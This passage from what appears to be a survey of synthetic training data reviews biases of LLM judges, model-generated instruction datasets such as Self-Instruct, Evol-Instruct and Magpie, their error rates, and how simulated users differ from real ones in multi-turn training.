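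Four judge models favoured answers with more varied sources more strongly than human researchers did. When the difference in source variety between an answer and its rival rose by one standard deviation in the answer's favour, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. Unlike the researchers, the models could not open the cited sources. Two of the models also strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no clear preference about length. Training a student model on the judge models' verdicts would reward it for citing more widely, even if the sources did not support what it wrote.

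*DSArena* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents that analyse data. In 500 comparisons, people chose the agent that generated more files 64.9% of the time, and judge models chose it 71.7% of the time. The judge models also favoured agents that made more tool calls more than people did, while people gave more weight to speed and visual presentation.

Judges also differ from one another. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison where the order of the answers changed the verdict. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%) and the correctness of the final answer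 (66.0%).

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how judges weigh the attributes. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts depended more on empathy than on correctness, and Gemma 4 31B's depended more on instruction following than on correctness. A developer who picks a judge also picks how much each attribute counts, and a reward model trained on that judge's verdicts will tend to reproduce that weighting.

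### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer exaggerates the bias, because a good model deserves to win often. Later studies looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are also the questions the judge finds hard, so it may be guessing.

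To separate the two explanations, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked again. Judges often chose that answer too. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, this tendency accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But on one test, Gemma 2 9B still gave its own worse answers a probability of winning 22.9 percentage points higher than it gave other models' worse answers.

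In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Each pair was shown in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for a given answer when neither was its own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, so it disfavoured its own answers.

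The researchers then had four of the models that favoured themselves choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking the models to reason step by step before the verdict sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

Judges can also favour models from their own family. Researchers usually measure this by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, this statistic mostly measured answer quality, with which it had a correlation of 0.95 across the four families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points, but Qwen's answers also did best with the panel as a whole. The Yi judge seemed unbiased because it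 gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, but Yi's answers did worst with the panel.

Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Judges from the other three families gave Qwen's answers 54.4% support and Yi's 42.1%. Support for each was 7.6 points higher when the judge came from the same family as the answers. The average increase across the four families was 6.7 points, and it persisted when the researchers used human labels to control for quality.

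Predictability may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. The average probability that a judge assigned to each token was about twice as high for text from its own family. When the researchers added this measure to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. Text can be both predictable and good, so this doesn't prove that judges favour text because it is predictable. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary predictability while holding quality constant.

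In Bradley–Terry terms, the family effect is a reward lead of about 0.27, larger than the lead for 100 extra words in the earlier example. A reward model could learn this effect only if it could recognise the family's style in the text, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also involved no training, whereas in preference leakage the student has learned from text written by a model related to the judge.

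### The case for machine judges

The main argument for machine judges is their low cost. Soumik paid about $0.001 per judgment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

Judge models agree moderately with people. The following figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and treated ties differently. Some of the reference labels in Cao and colleagues' work also came from AI or from benchmark criteria.

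| Study | Judges | Agreement with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the best prompt | 71.0% |
| *DSArena* | Several judges on data analysis | About two thirds |
| Cao and colleagues | Average of 21 judges | 66.5% |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Average of 50 open judges | 57.7%, or 62.5% after averaging both orders |
| Awuni and colleagues | Panel of four families | 57.1% |

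People also disagree with one another, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target for a judge model. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three annotators for unreliable work, and the other two gave the same label to 66.5% of 400 pairs. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven people judged 21 contentious pairs and agreed on the winner only 57.6% of the time. When labels are this noisy, a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time may be about as good as another person.

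But agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors tend to favour the same kind of answer, which matters more for training than how many errors there are. Suppose people choose the better answer 80% of the time, which gives it a reward lead of 1.39. If careless annotators then flip a fifth of the labels at random, the rate falls to 68% and the lead to 0.75. The reward model still favours the better answer and learns no preference for length from the random flips, whereas a judge with a consistent bias towards length would train it to favour long answers. Two judges with the same agreement rate can therefore produce very different student models. This is a reason to prefer human labels only to the extent that human errors are random, and the human preference for longer answers shows that some are not.

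Better prompts help some judges. Soumik combined a list of criteria, step-by-step reasoning and judging the answers in both orders. This raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to be statistically reliable.

Another option is to rotate several judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, simulated this with scores from five judges, treating the ranking by the whole panel as correct. A single judge ranked the wrong model first in 51% of trials. Rotating all five judges cut this to 20% with the same number of judge calls. Rotation cancels differences in strictness between judges, but not a bias they share, such as the preference for markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

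Human labels can also correct how a judge weighs attributes. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights for them from reference labels, which raised average agreement from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested with both methods. Reweighting cannot help when the judge gets an attribute wrong, for instance by missing a factual error.

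## Instructions: how models write their own training tasks

Each example in an instruction dataset consists of an instruction, sometimes an input to apply it to, and an output for the student model to imitate. People write such examples slowly and mostly think of familiar tasks, so developers began using language models to write them. The generating model then determines both the tasks and the answers the student is trained on.

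### Self-Instruct

The best-known method comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. The generator was GPT-3, an OpenAI model without any training in following instructions. The method is a loop:

1. Draw eight instructions at random from the pool, six from the human seeds and two from those the model has already written.
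2. Show them to the model as examples and have it write new instructions.
3. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of answers.
4. Have the model write an input and an output. For classification tasks it picks the output first and then writes an input to match.
5. Discard instructions that closely resemble one already in the pool, or that mention things a text model can't handle, such as images.
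6. Add the rest to the pool and start again.

For classification tasks, the model writes the label before the input, which corrects a bias. When it wrote inputs first for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences, so nearly every example had the same label.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

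Step 5 measures resemblance with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, relative to their lengths. The cut-off is 0.7. "Write a poem about autumn" and "Write a poem about winter" share four words out of five and score 0.8, so the loop drops the second. "Compose some verses on the fall season" shares no words with the first and stays, although it means the same thing. The filter therefore enforces variety in wording, which is only loosely related to variety in topics.

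Nothing else in the loop steers the model towards topics that the seeds lack. Three quarters of the examples in each prompt come from the same 175 seed tasks, however large the pool grows. Wang and colleagues found that many new instructions shared few words with any seed, but the poems show that this is weak evidence of new topics. They also expected the student to improve most on tasks that are common in pretraining text, leaving it brittle on unusual ones.

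Later methods use parts of this recipe. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 seeds, and *SeRL* (2025) keeps the 0.7 cut-off. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of its seeds with new instructions as it goes, using logs from the student's training to choose them.

Wrong answers enter at step 4, and no later step checks whether the output is correct. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 examples, the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them and the input suited the instruction in 79%, but the output was correct in only 58%. All three parts were sound in 54%. The prompts for writing inputs and outputs always use the seed tasks as examples, so these errors don't spread within the loop, but the student is trained on them.

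Better answers helped the student more than extra tasks did. Human ratings almost stopped improving beyond about 16,000 instructions. When a newer version of InstructGPT rewrote the outputs for the same instructions and inputs, a student trained on the new outputs did 10% better.

### Evol-Instruct: making tasks harder

Self-Instruct's instructions average only 16 words, and its loop doesn't control their difficulty. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder. In each round, the method picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction. Five deepen the task by adding a constraint, widening the scope of the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth has the model write a new, rarer task in the same domain.

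A model might first rewrite "Write to a landlord about a broken boiler" as "Write to a landlord about a broken boiler, citing the repair clause in the lease." In a second round, it might add that the student must work out a fair rent reduction before writing. The prompts for these rewrites specify tasks that are only "a bit harder" and limit the additions to 10 or 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex tasks would make the student worse at ordinary ones.

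The same model answers each new instruction, and four rules filter out failures. The method rejects a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer contains only punctuation and filler words. It also rejects a rewrite if the answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", which suggests that the model struggled. None of the rules checks whether an answer is correct. The last rule favours confident mistakes, because it removes the short apologies that models often give when they can't do a task but keeps fluent wrong answers.

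Four rounds of rewriting expanded the Alpaca dataset, which had grown from the 175 Self-Instruct seeds, from 52,000 instructions to 250,000. Each round has a one-in-six chance of using the prompt for a new task, so if every rewrite succeeds, an instruction has a (5/6)⁴, or 48%, chance of going through all four rounds without it. Even with that prompt, the model is told to stay in the same domain, so the method adds difficulty more reliably than breadth.

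The extra difficulty helped. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of these instructions and compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations that real users had shared. ChatGPT had written the answers in both datasets. In blind comparisons by ten annotators, the first model's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on a new test with many hard tasks, and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own, easier test.

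The rewriting prompts reflect their designers' ideas of what makes a task hard, which don't suit every field. Asking for a faster algorithm makes sense for programming but not for casual conversation. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) has the model do this design work too. The model lists ways to complicate an instruction, plans which to use, rewrites the instruction and reviews the result.

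### Magpie: drawing tasks from a chat model

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) generated instructions without seeds. Software that runs a chat model puts fixed markers around each user message to show who is speaking. The researchers gave Llama 3, a chat model from Meta, only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues any text with something likely, Llama 3 wrote a message that a user might send. The researchers then submitted that message as a normal request and recorded the answer.

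Two sizes of Llama 3 produced 4 million examples this way, at about $0.12 per thousand for the smaller model and $1.10 for the larger. A student trained on 300,000 examples from the smaller model won 22.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. A student trained on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples from the same model won 7.2%, though the difference in dataset size makes the comparison imperfect. A student trained on 652,000 real user conversations won 14.6%.

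Magpie generates instructions without visible seed tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 instead draws on an implicit memory of the instructions in its fine-tuning data. Meta has not published that data, so outsiders can't check it for gaps as they can with Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks.

To measure topic coverage, the researchers placed instructions on a two-dimensional map where similar ones lie close together. Magpie's instructions covered the whole area occupied by three older generated datasets. But the map doesn't show how evenly tasks are spread across that area, and over half of Magpie's tasks were requests for information, while few involved mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student trained on filtered data from the larger model scored 47.9%, compared with 71.7% for Meta's own chat model. Adding 150,000 generated tasks in mathematics, code and reasoning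 raised the student's score to 63.1%, so a developer who notices a gap in topics can easily narrow it.

### Errors in four instruction datasets

Das and colleagues examined 200 examples from each of four generated datasets: Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions, Cleaned Alpaca and GPT-4-LLM. They sorted the errors into four types.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomprehensible instruction | A request to describe a photo that isn't there |
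| Inconsistent input | A request to find sentences that refute a statement, followed by a single statement about the Amazon rainforest |
| Inconsistent output | A request to list bordering countries, one per line, with the answer "(a)" |
| Incorrect output | "No" as the answer to whether keys could sit on top of a car while their owners went swimming |

They also marked each task as closed, with a specific, objective answer, or open, such as a creative task. Closed tasks had more errors, which is partly to be expected because they accept far fewer answers. The student therefore learns from examples that are least reliable on the tasks that most need precision.

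The researchers counted more than 100 errors but no case in which the model admitted being unsure of the right answer. (For this count they give the number of examples as "over 500" rather than 800, so an exact error rate can't be calculated.) Some outputs were refusals, such as an apology for being unable to see the photo, but these concerned missing material rather than doubt about a fact. When the model lacked information, it often invented something. Asked to design a flag for Mars, GPT-3 described a tricolour that a Russian scientist had supposedly designed in 1958. A student model trained on such data learns to imitate these answers without seeing any examples of expressed doubt.

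### What wrong answers do to the student

To test the effect of errors directly, Das and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets and corrupted half of them. A script replaced "True" with "False" or swapped a number for a random one, and GPT-4 changed the meaning of longer answers to make them wrong. Llama 2 did worse after fine-tuning on the corrupted version of Supernatural Instructions, a human-written dataset, than on the original.

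In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic mistakes, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, into worked solutions to GSM8K problems. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data, varying the amount of corruption. With two attempts per problem, accuracy averaged 13.8% when every training example contained an error, compared with 43.6% when the data was correct. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how much of the fine-tuning data had been wrong.

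Reinforcement learning reached 69.3% after fine-tuning on eight three-line additions with wrong sums, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% without fine-tuning. Eight additions with correct sums led to 60.9%, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. But the pattern supports the researchers' explanation that fine-tuning taught the model how to lay out a solution, while it learned to get solutions right through reinforcement learning.

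This rescue requires a correct answer to check against. It worked for one small model, on the kind of problem the model had been trained on. Open-ended answers about history or medicine usually have no such check, so a later stage is less likely to remove false claims from them.

### Human and machine instructions compared

Das and colleagues also compared human and generated datasets by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets. They repeated this with three random samples and averaged the results. The scores below measure how many words the students' answers shared with reference answers (Rouge F1, from 0 to 1) on two test collections, FLAN and Instructions in the Wild.

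| Training data | Written by | FLAN | Instructions in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Model | 0.121 | 0.191 |
| Supernatural Instructions | People | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| Self-Instruct | Model | 0.051 | 0.069 |

The researchers' own figures show that Cleaned Alpaca, a generated dataset, did better on FLAN than Supernatural Instructions, a human one. Their text incorrectly says that both human datasets beat both generated ones there. On Instructions in the Wild, which has more open-ended prompts, Cleaned Alpaca came first by a wide margin. On a second measure, based on similarity of meaning, it again ranked second on FLAN and first on Instructions in the Wild.

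Which dataset was used therefore predicts more here than who wrote it. Alpaca and Self-Instruct started from the same seed tasks, yet the student trained on Alpaca scored more than twice as high on both tests. A likely reason is that Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. One clearer sign of harm from generated data came from a manual check of 50 FLAN answers, in which the students trained on generated data made up significantly more facts.

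### Error rates and topics in newer datasets

Error rates in recent model-written training data vary widely. *When2Call* (2025), which built a dataset about when a chatbot should use an external tool, inspected a sample of each batch, listed the mistakes and adjusted its prompt. In the final version, 94% of 150 answers and 82% of 100 questions passed inspection. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a model judge checked 40 generated training answers against outside sources and found clearly false claims in 11, or 16 counting less certain cases. With such a small sample and a single judge, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

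Larger seed collections may reduce errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) studied generated documents rather than instructions. A model judge found factual errors in 15.1% of documents from a generator that started with 10 billion tokens of source text, and in 8.7% when the generator started with 50 billion.

The range of tasks has widened most where developers base them on existing documents. *FineInstructions* (2026) used 4.3 million templates, such as a request to summarise a given topic, to generate about 1.08 billion instructions from pretraining documents. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions, though that could still be nearly a million. The number of different templates in use grew with the number of documents raised to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents bring only about 1.7 times as many templates. Most of the growth therefore consists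 of familiar tasks applied to new material.

Generated instructions are sometimes more varied than human ones. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) compared lexical diversity, a measure of variety in vocabulary, across 15 datasets. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, scored highest at 86.6, while the generated datasets Alpaca and Evol-Instruct scored 64.1 and 60.2. But three other collections of human conversations scored between 58 and 60, and the paper's own generated dataset, which draws on real material, scored 77.2. A dataset with varied vocabulary can still lack some kinds of task. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) reports that many datasets contain too few complex, multi-step or specialist instructions.

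### The teacher's style

If fine-tuning mostly teaches form, as Misra and colleagues argue, then a student model should pick up its teacher's style as well as its answers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models write concise reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1's is more detailed. The researchers used student models that had not yet been trained to chat, partly so that an earlier teacher's style wouldn't clash with the new one.

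Style can also distort comparisons between teachers. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), by several of the *Magpie* researchers, tested 20 teachers with five small students. In one comparison of seven teachers, GPT-4's student had the lowest average score, 5.7, while the student of the much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 14.9. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the GPT-based judges preferred longer ones.

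### Stronger teachers, more teachers and checked answers

Length is unlikely to explain everything, because bigger teachers often did no better than smaller ones from their own family. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 beat the 27-billion-parameter version with almost every student, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the 405-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, meaning that a student learns less from answers to which it assigns very low probability. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own family. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was one of the two best teachers, so size alone did not make a teacher worse.

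*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in more than 1,000 experiments on mathematics, code and science. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the target benchmarks but was the better teacher. These tasks have mostly objective answers, so a judge's taste in style can't explain the result. But in *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which used problems that combine images and text, both of the stronger teachers tested raised the student's average by at least 4.5 points. A better teacher often helps, but developers can't identify one from benchmark scores alone.

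Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none gave a significant improvement. This fits the finding that a wrong solution can still teach the student how to set out its reasoning. *OpenMMReasoner* reported a gain, from 50.5 to 55.2, after increasing the number of verified answers per question from one to eight. But it kept only verified answers in both cases, so the gain came from having more answers, not from checking them. These results come from reasoning tests, so they are little guide to whether checking helps with the invented facts that worried Das and colleagues, which a student may memorise.

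When no answer key exists, automatic checks can also miss mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. *SeRL* generates several answers to each instruction and measures how many agree with the most common one. It drops instructions with very high or very low agreement to control difficulty. An instruction can pass this filter even if its most common answer is wrong.

The evidence for using several teachers is less direct. Guha and colleagues varied the sources of the questions rather than the teachers, and found that using the best one or two sources worked better than using eight or sixteen. The best source of mathematics questions was model-written and scored 58.8, while a human-written source scored 58.5. They also found that drawing up to 16 answers per question from one teacher gave significant gains by enlarging the dataset. Those answers still share the teacher's style and many of its misconceptions.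 A second teacher would vary the style, but it would correct fewer factual errors than if the two models' errors were independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

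## Simulated dialogues: what goes wrong when models play both sides

Most instruction examples end after one answer, but real users go on to add something they forgot, object or give up. Training an assistant to handle this takes conversations of several turns. Real ones are expensive to collect and often private, so developers have a model play the user as well as the assistant.

### How two prompted models hold a conversation

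The developer writes two prompts, which can go to the same model or to different ones. One tells the model to act as a user with a goal, such as getting a refund, and lists the facts that this user knows. The other tells the model to act as the assistant. A program sends the conversation so far to each side in turn and adds the reply, until the simulated user writes an end marker or the conversation reaches a length limit.

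Chat models are fine-tuned to write complete, orderly and helpful messages as the assistant, so playing a user goes against their training. The program running the dialogue also usually has to label the assistant's messages as user messages when it passes them to the model playing the user, because that model learned to reply to user messages.

Developers use the resulting conversations in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a student model learns to imitate the assistant's turns. In reinforcement learning, the assistant talks to the simulated user, and a judge or a program scores the conversation. In this case the assistant doesn't learn to copy the simulated user's words, but those words determine which situations it practises.

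### Swapped roles and digressions

Das and colleagues looked for flaws in two sets of simulated conversations. In one of them, CAMEL AI-Society, a model playing a user with one occupation instructs a model playing an assistant with a different one. In one conversation, an accountant was supposed to instruct an actor in preparing financial reports. By the ninth message, the actor was answering "Next request, please" after the accountant had promised to enter the expenses instead of telling the actor to do it.

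Conversations with swapped roles averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. Longer conversations have more chances for a swap, so this difference would appear even if the risk per message were constant. Swaps were rare in the first six messages, which is better evidence that models become more likely to swap roles as a conversation goes on. Swap rates also differed up to tenfold between occupations, and conversation length did not explain the difference.

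The other set came from Solo Performance Prompting, in which a single model writes the lines of several characters who solve a problem together. In a puzzle about which neighbour owned which flowers and instrument, the characters included a florist and a musician, who listed the flowers and instruments that the puzzle had already named. Of 200 conversations, 66 strayed from the task. The final answer was right in 53.0% of those and 72.4% of the rest. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but hard puzzles may cause both digressions and wrong answers.

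To find out whether digressions are specific to models, the researchers had a language model sort the 200 conversations into 80 "human-like" and 120 "agent-like" ones, because human annotators struggled to tell the groups apart. Digressions were about equally common in both groups (35% and 32%), though those in the agent-like group were more often completely off topic. Models had written all 200 conversations, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people digress.

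Das and colleagues did not train a model on the dialogues, so their results don't show whether a student model would pick up these flaws. At least one of the flaws, role-swapping, persists in newer models. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) lists it among three common failures of models fine-tuned to act as users, and its training method gives no reward to any conversation in which it happens.

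### How simulated users differ from real ones

A simulated user can stay in its role and still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and both dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

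Three other studies compared simulated users with people talking to chatbots: Gul and colleagues, *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), and *PRISM-X* (2026). The table combines some of their results with those of Zhou and colleagues.

| Measure | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
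| Share of the request revealed in the first message | 56% | 70–77% (two recent models) | Gul and colleagues |
| Variety of wording across opening messages | 94.0% | 74.4% (GPT-4o) | Naous and colleagues |
| Agreement with and praise for the assistant, from 1 to 10 | 1.18 | 3.41 | *PRISM-X* |

These habits make the agent's job easier. In the τ-bench experiment, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.4% to 84.4% for a newer agent, GPT-5.5, with three frontier models as simulated users. It gives the same 63.6% for people. If that figure comes from the older agent's conversations, part of the wider gap is due to a better agent rather than easier users.

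Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do τ-bench's retail tasks with an agent. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

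People assigned to play a customer can't really lose interest in the purchase, so *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real conversations to measure how customers lose patience. It drew on 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its customers, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the real one. The simulated messages were close to the real ones for customers who eventually paid. For the others, the simulated customer would ask about the price when the real one would say "not now" and stop. Only 13.5% of these simulated messages expressed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, while 40.1% of the simulated messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 21.9% of the real ones.

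Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient when playing a customer reduced the average error to a fifth. But the instruction didn't indicate which customers were uninterested, so the model also made eventual buyers too reluctant, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers barely changed.

Some newer models object too often when they simulate users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right. In one case, the assistant agreed with the user's mistaken argument about black holes, and the simulated user refuted the argument it was supposed to believe.

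Simulated users based on Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements, as people do, but pushed back about twice as often. Language models assigned all of these labels, and under one alternative judge, GPT-6 Luna and real users were almost equally sensitive to being challenged. Even so, a developer can't assume that every simulated user is too agreeable, or correct for it by making them all ruder by the same amount.

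### A complaint that never comes

Suppose an assistant is practising with a simulated customer whose refund is three weeks late. It unhelpfully replies that refunds take ten days. A real customer might call this ridiculous, but the simulated one is too polite. It says, "Thank you, I'll keep an eye on my account", and ends the conversation. A judge model then gives the exchange 9 out of 10 because it is courteous and the customer seems satisfied.

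Olmo 3's training measured each attempt against the average of its group. With this method, if eight attempts all end with the customer thanking the assistant and score 9, the training signal is zero and the assistant learns nothing. If the customer complains each time instead, four attempts might recover and score 8, while the other four repeat the ten-day rule and score 3. The average is then 5.5, so training pushes the assistant towards the first four with a signal of +2.5 and away from the others with a signal of −2.5.

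If the developer trains the student to imitate the conversations, it will have no example of an answer to a complaint. Testing the assistant with the same simulated customer won't reveal this gap, because that customer doesn't complain. A program that checks whether the refund went through would catch the unhelpful answer, but it wouldn't add complaints to the conversations.

The example is hypothetical, but Zhou and colleagues measured parts of it. Their simulated users used less accusatory language than people did and more often changed their approach politely. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, its scores were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and 18% for its overall quality. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

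### Do assistants trained this way do worse with people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by changing only the simulated user. One was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with each, using the same judges and training method. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better answer at every turn for at least five turns.

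The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people noticed no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model.

The judges' scores had not shown this beforehand. With its own practice partner, the role-play-trained assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. In a similar comparison, the gap widened as conversations went on. Participants often found the role-play-trained assistant thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points.

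More elaborate role-playing, with personalities such as an impatient user, raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 55.4% to 61.3% on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests. The fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4%, but the test may favour that simulator because WildBench comes from the same source as its fine-tuning data. The choice of simulator made no clear difference for mathematics and coding, where success depends less on handling the user.

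*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tested simulated conversations as training data for a model to imitate. The researchers used an automated search to write personality instructions for simulated customers, and kept the instructions that made the conversations most like real ones. Annotators took these customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for standard simulated customers and 80.0% for actual people. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of a 31-billion-parameter agent on successful conversations with standard customers, and another on an equally large mixture of conversations with both kinds of customer.

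In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, and the other agent completed 29.5%. If the chats were evenly divided between the agents, this difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is stronger evidence, but still not conclusive.

Some skills carry over from simulated users to real ones without this help. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent for mobile robots that asks the user for clarification when it can't tell which object to find. The agent succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a person and 29 with the simulated user, although people's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's averaged 30.2. Most of the few extra failures with people came when a short answer fitted more than one object. The user only had to identify an object, so patience and changes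 of mind probably mattered little.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

The fine-tuned simulator that Suh and colleagues used follows a method from Naous and colleagues. Naous and colleagues trained a model on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict each user message from the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal. The model also learned when users stop replying. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, so even this simulator depends partly on generated data. Starting from a pretrained model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant.

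With this simulated user, GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But an assistant can also fail because the simulated user never explains the task, so a lower score isn't necessarily more realistic. Gul and colleagues found that the simulator from Naous and colleagues conveyed 64.2% of the details of a request on average, compared with 96.0% in real conversations.

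To improve on this, Gul and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewards a simulator both for conveying the request and for sounding like a person. A small classifier judges whether the simulator sounds like a person, and they retrain the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations so that the simulator can't keep exploiting the same weakness in it. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced conversations that were both complete and natural 46.2% of the time. The rate was 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a role-playing prompt, and 80.2% for real conversations.

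Replacing the classifier with a language model judge made the simulator less natural than giving it no reward for naturalness. Without such a reward, 42.0% of conversations passed the naturalness test, compared with 14.0% when the reward was a judge's scores and 24.5% when it was a judge's choices between real and simulated conversations. This kind of judge, which overrates polite conversations, is therefore a poor tool for making simulated users less polite.

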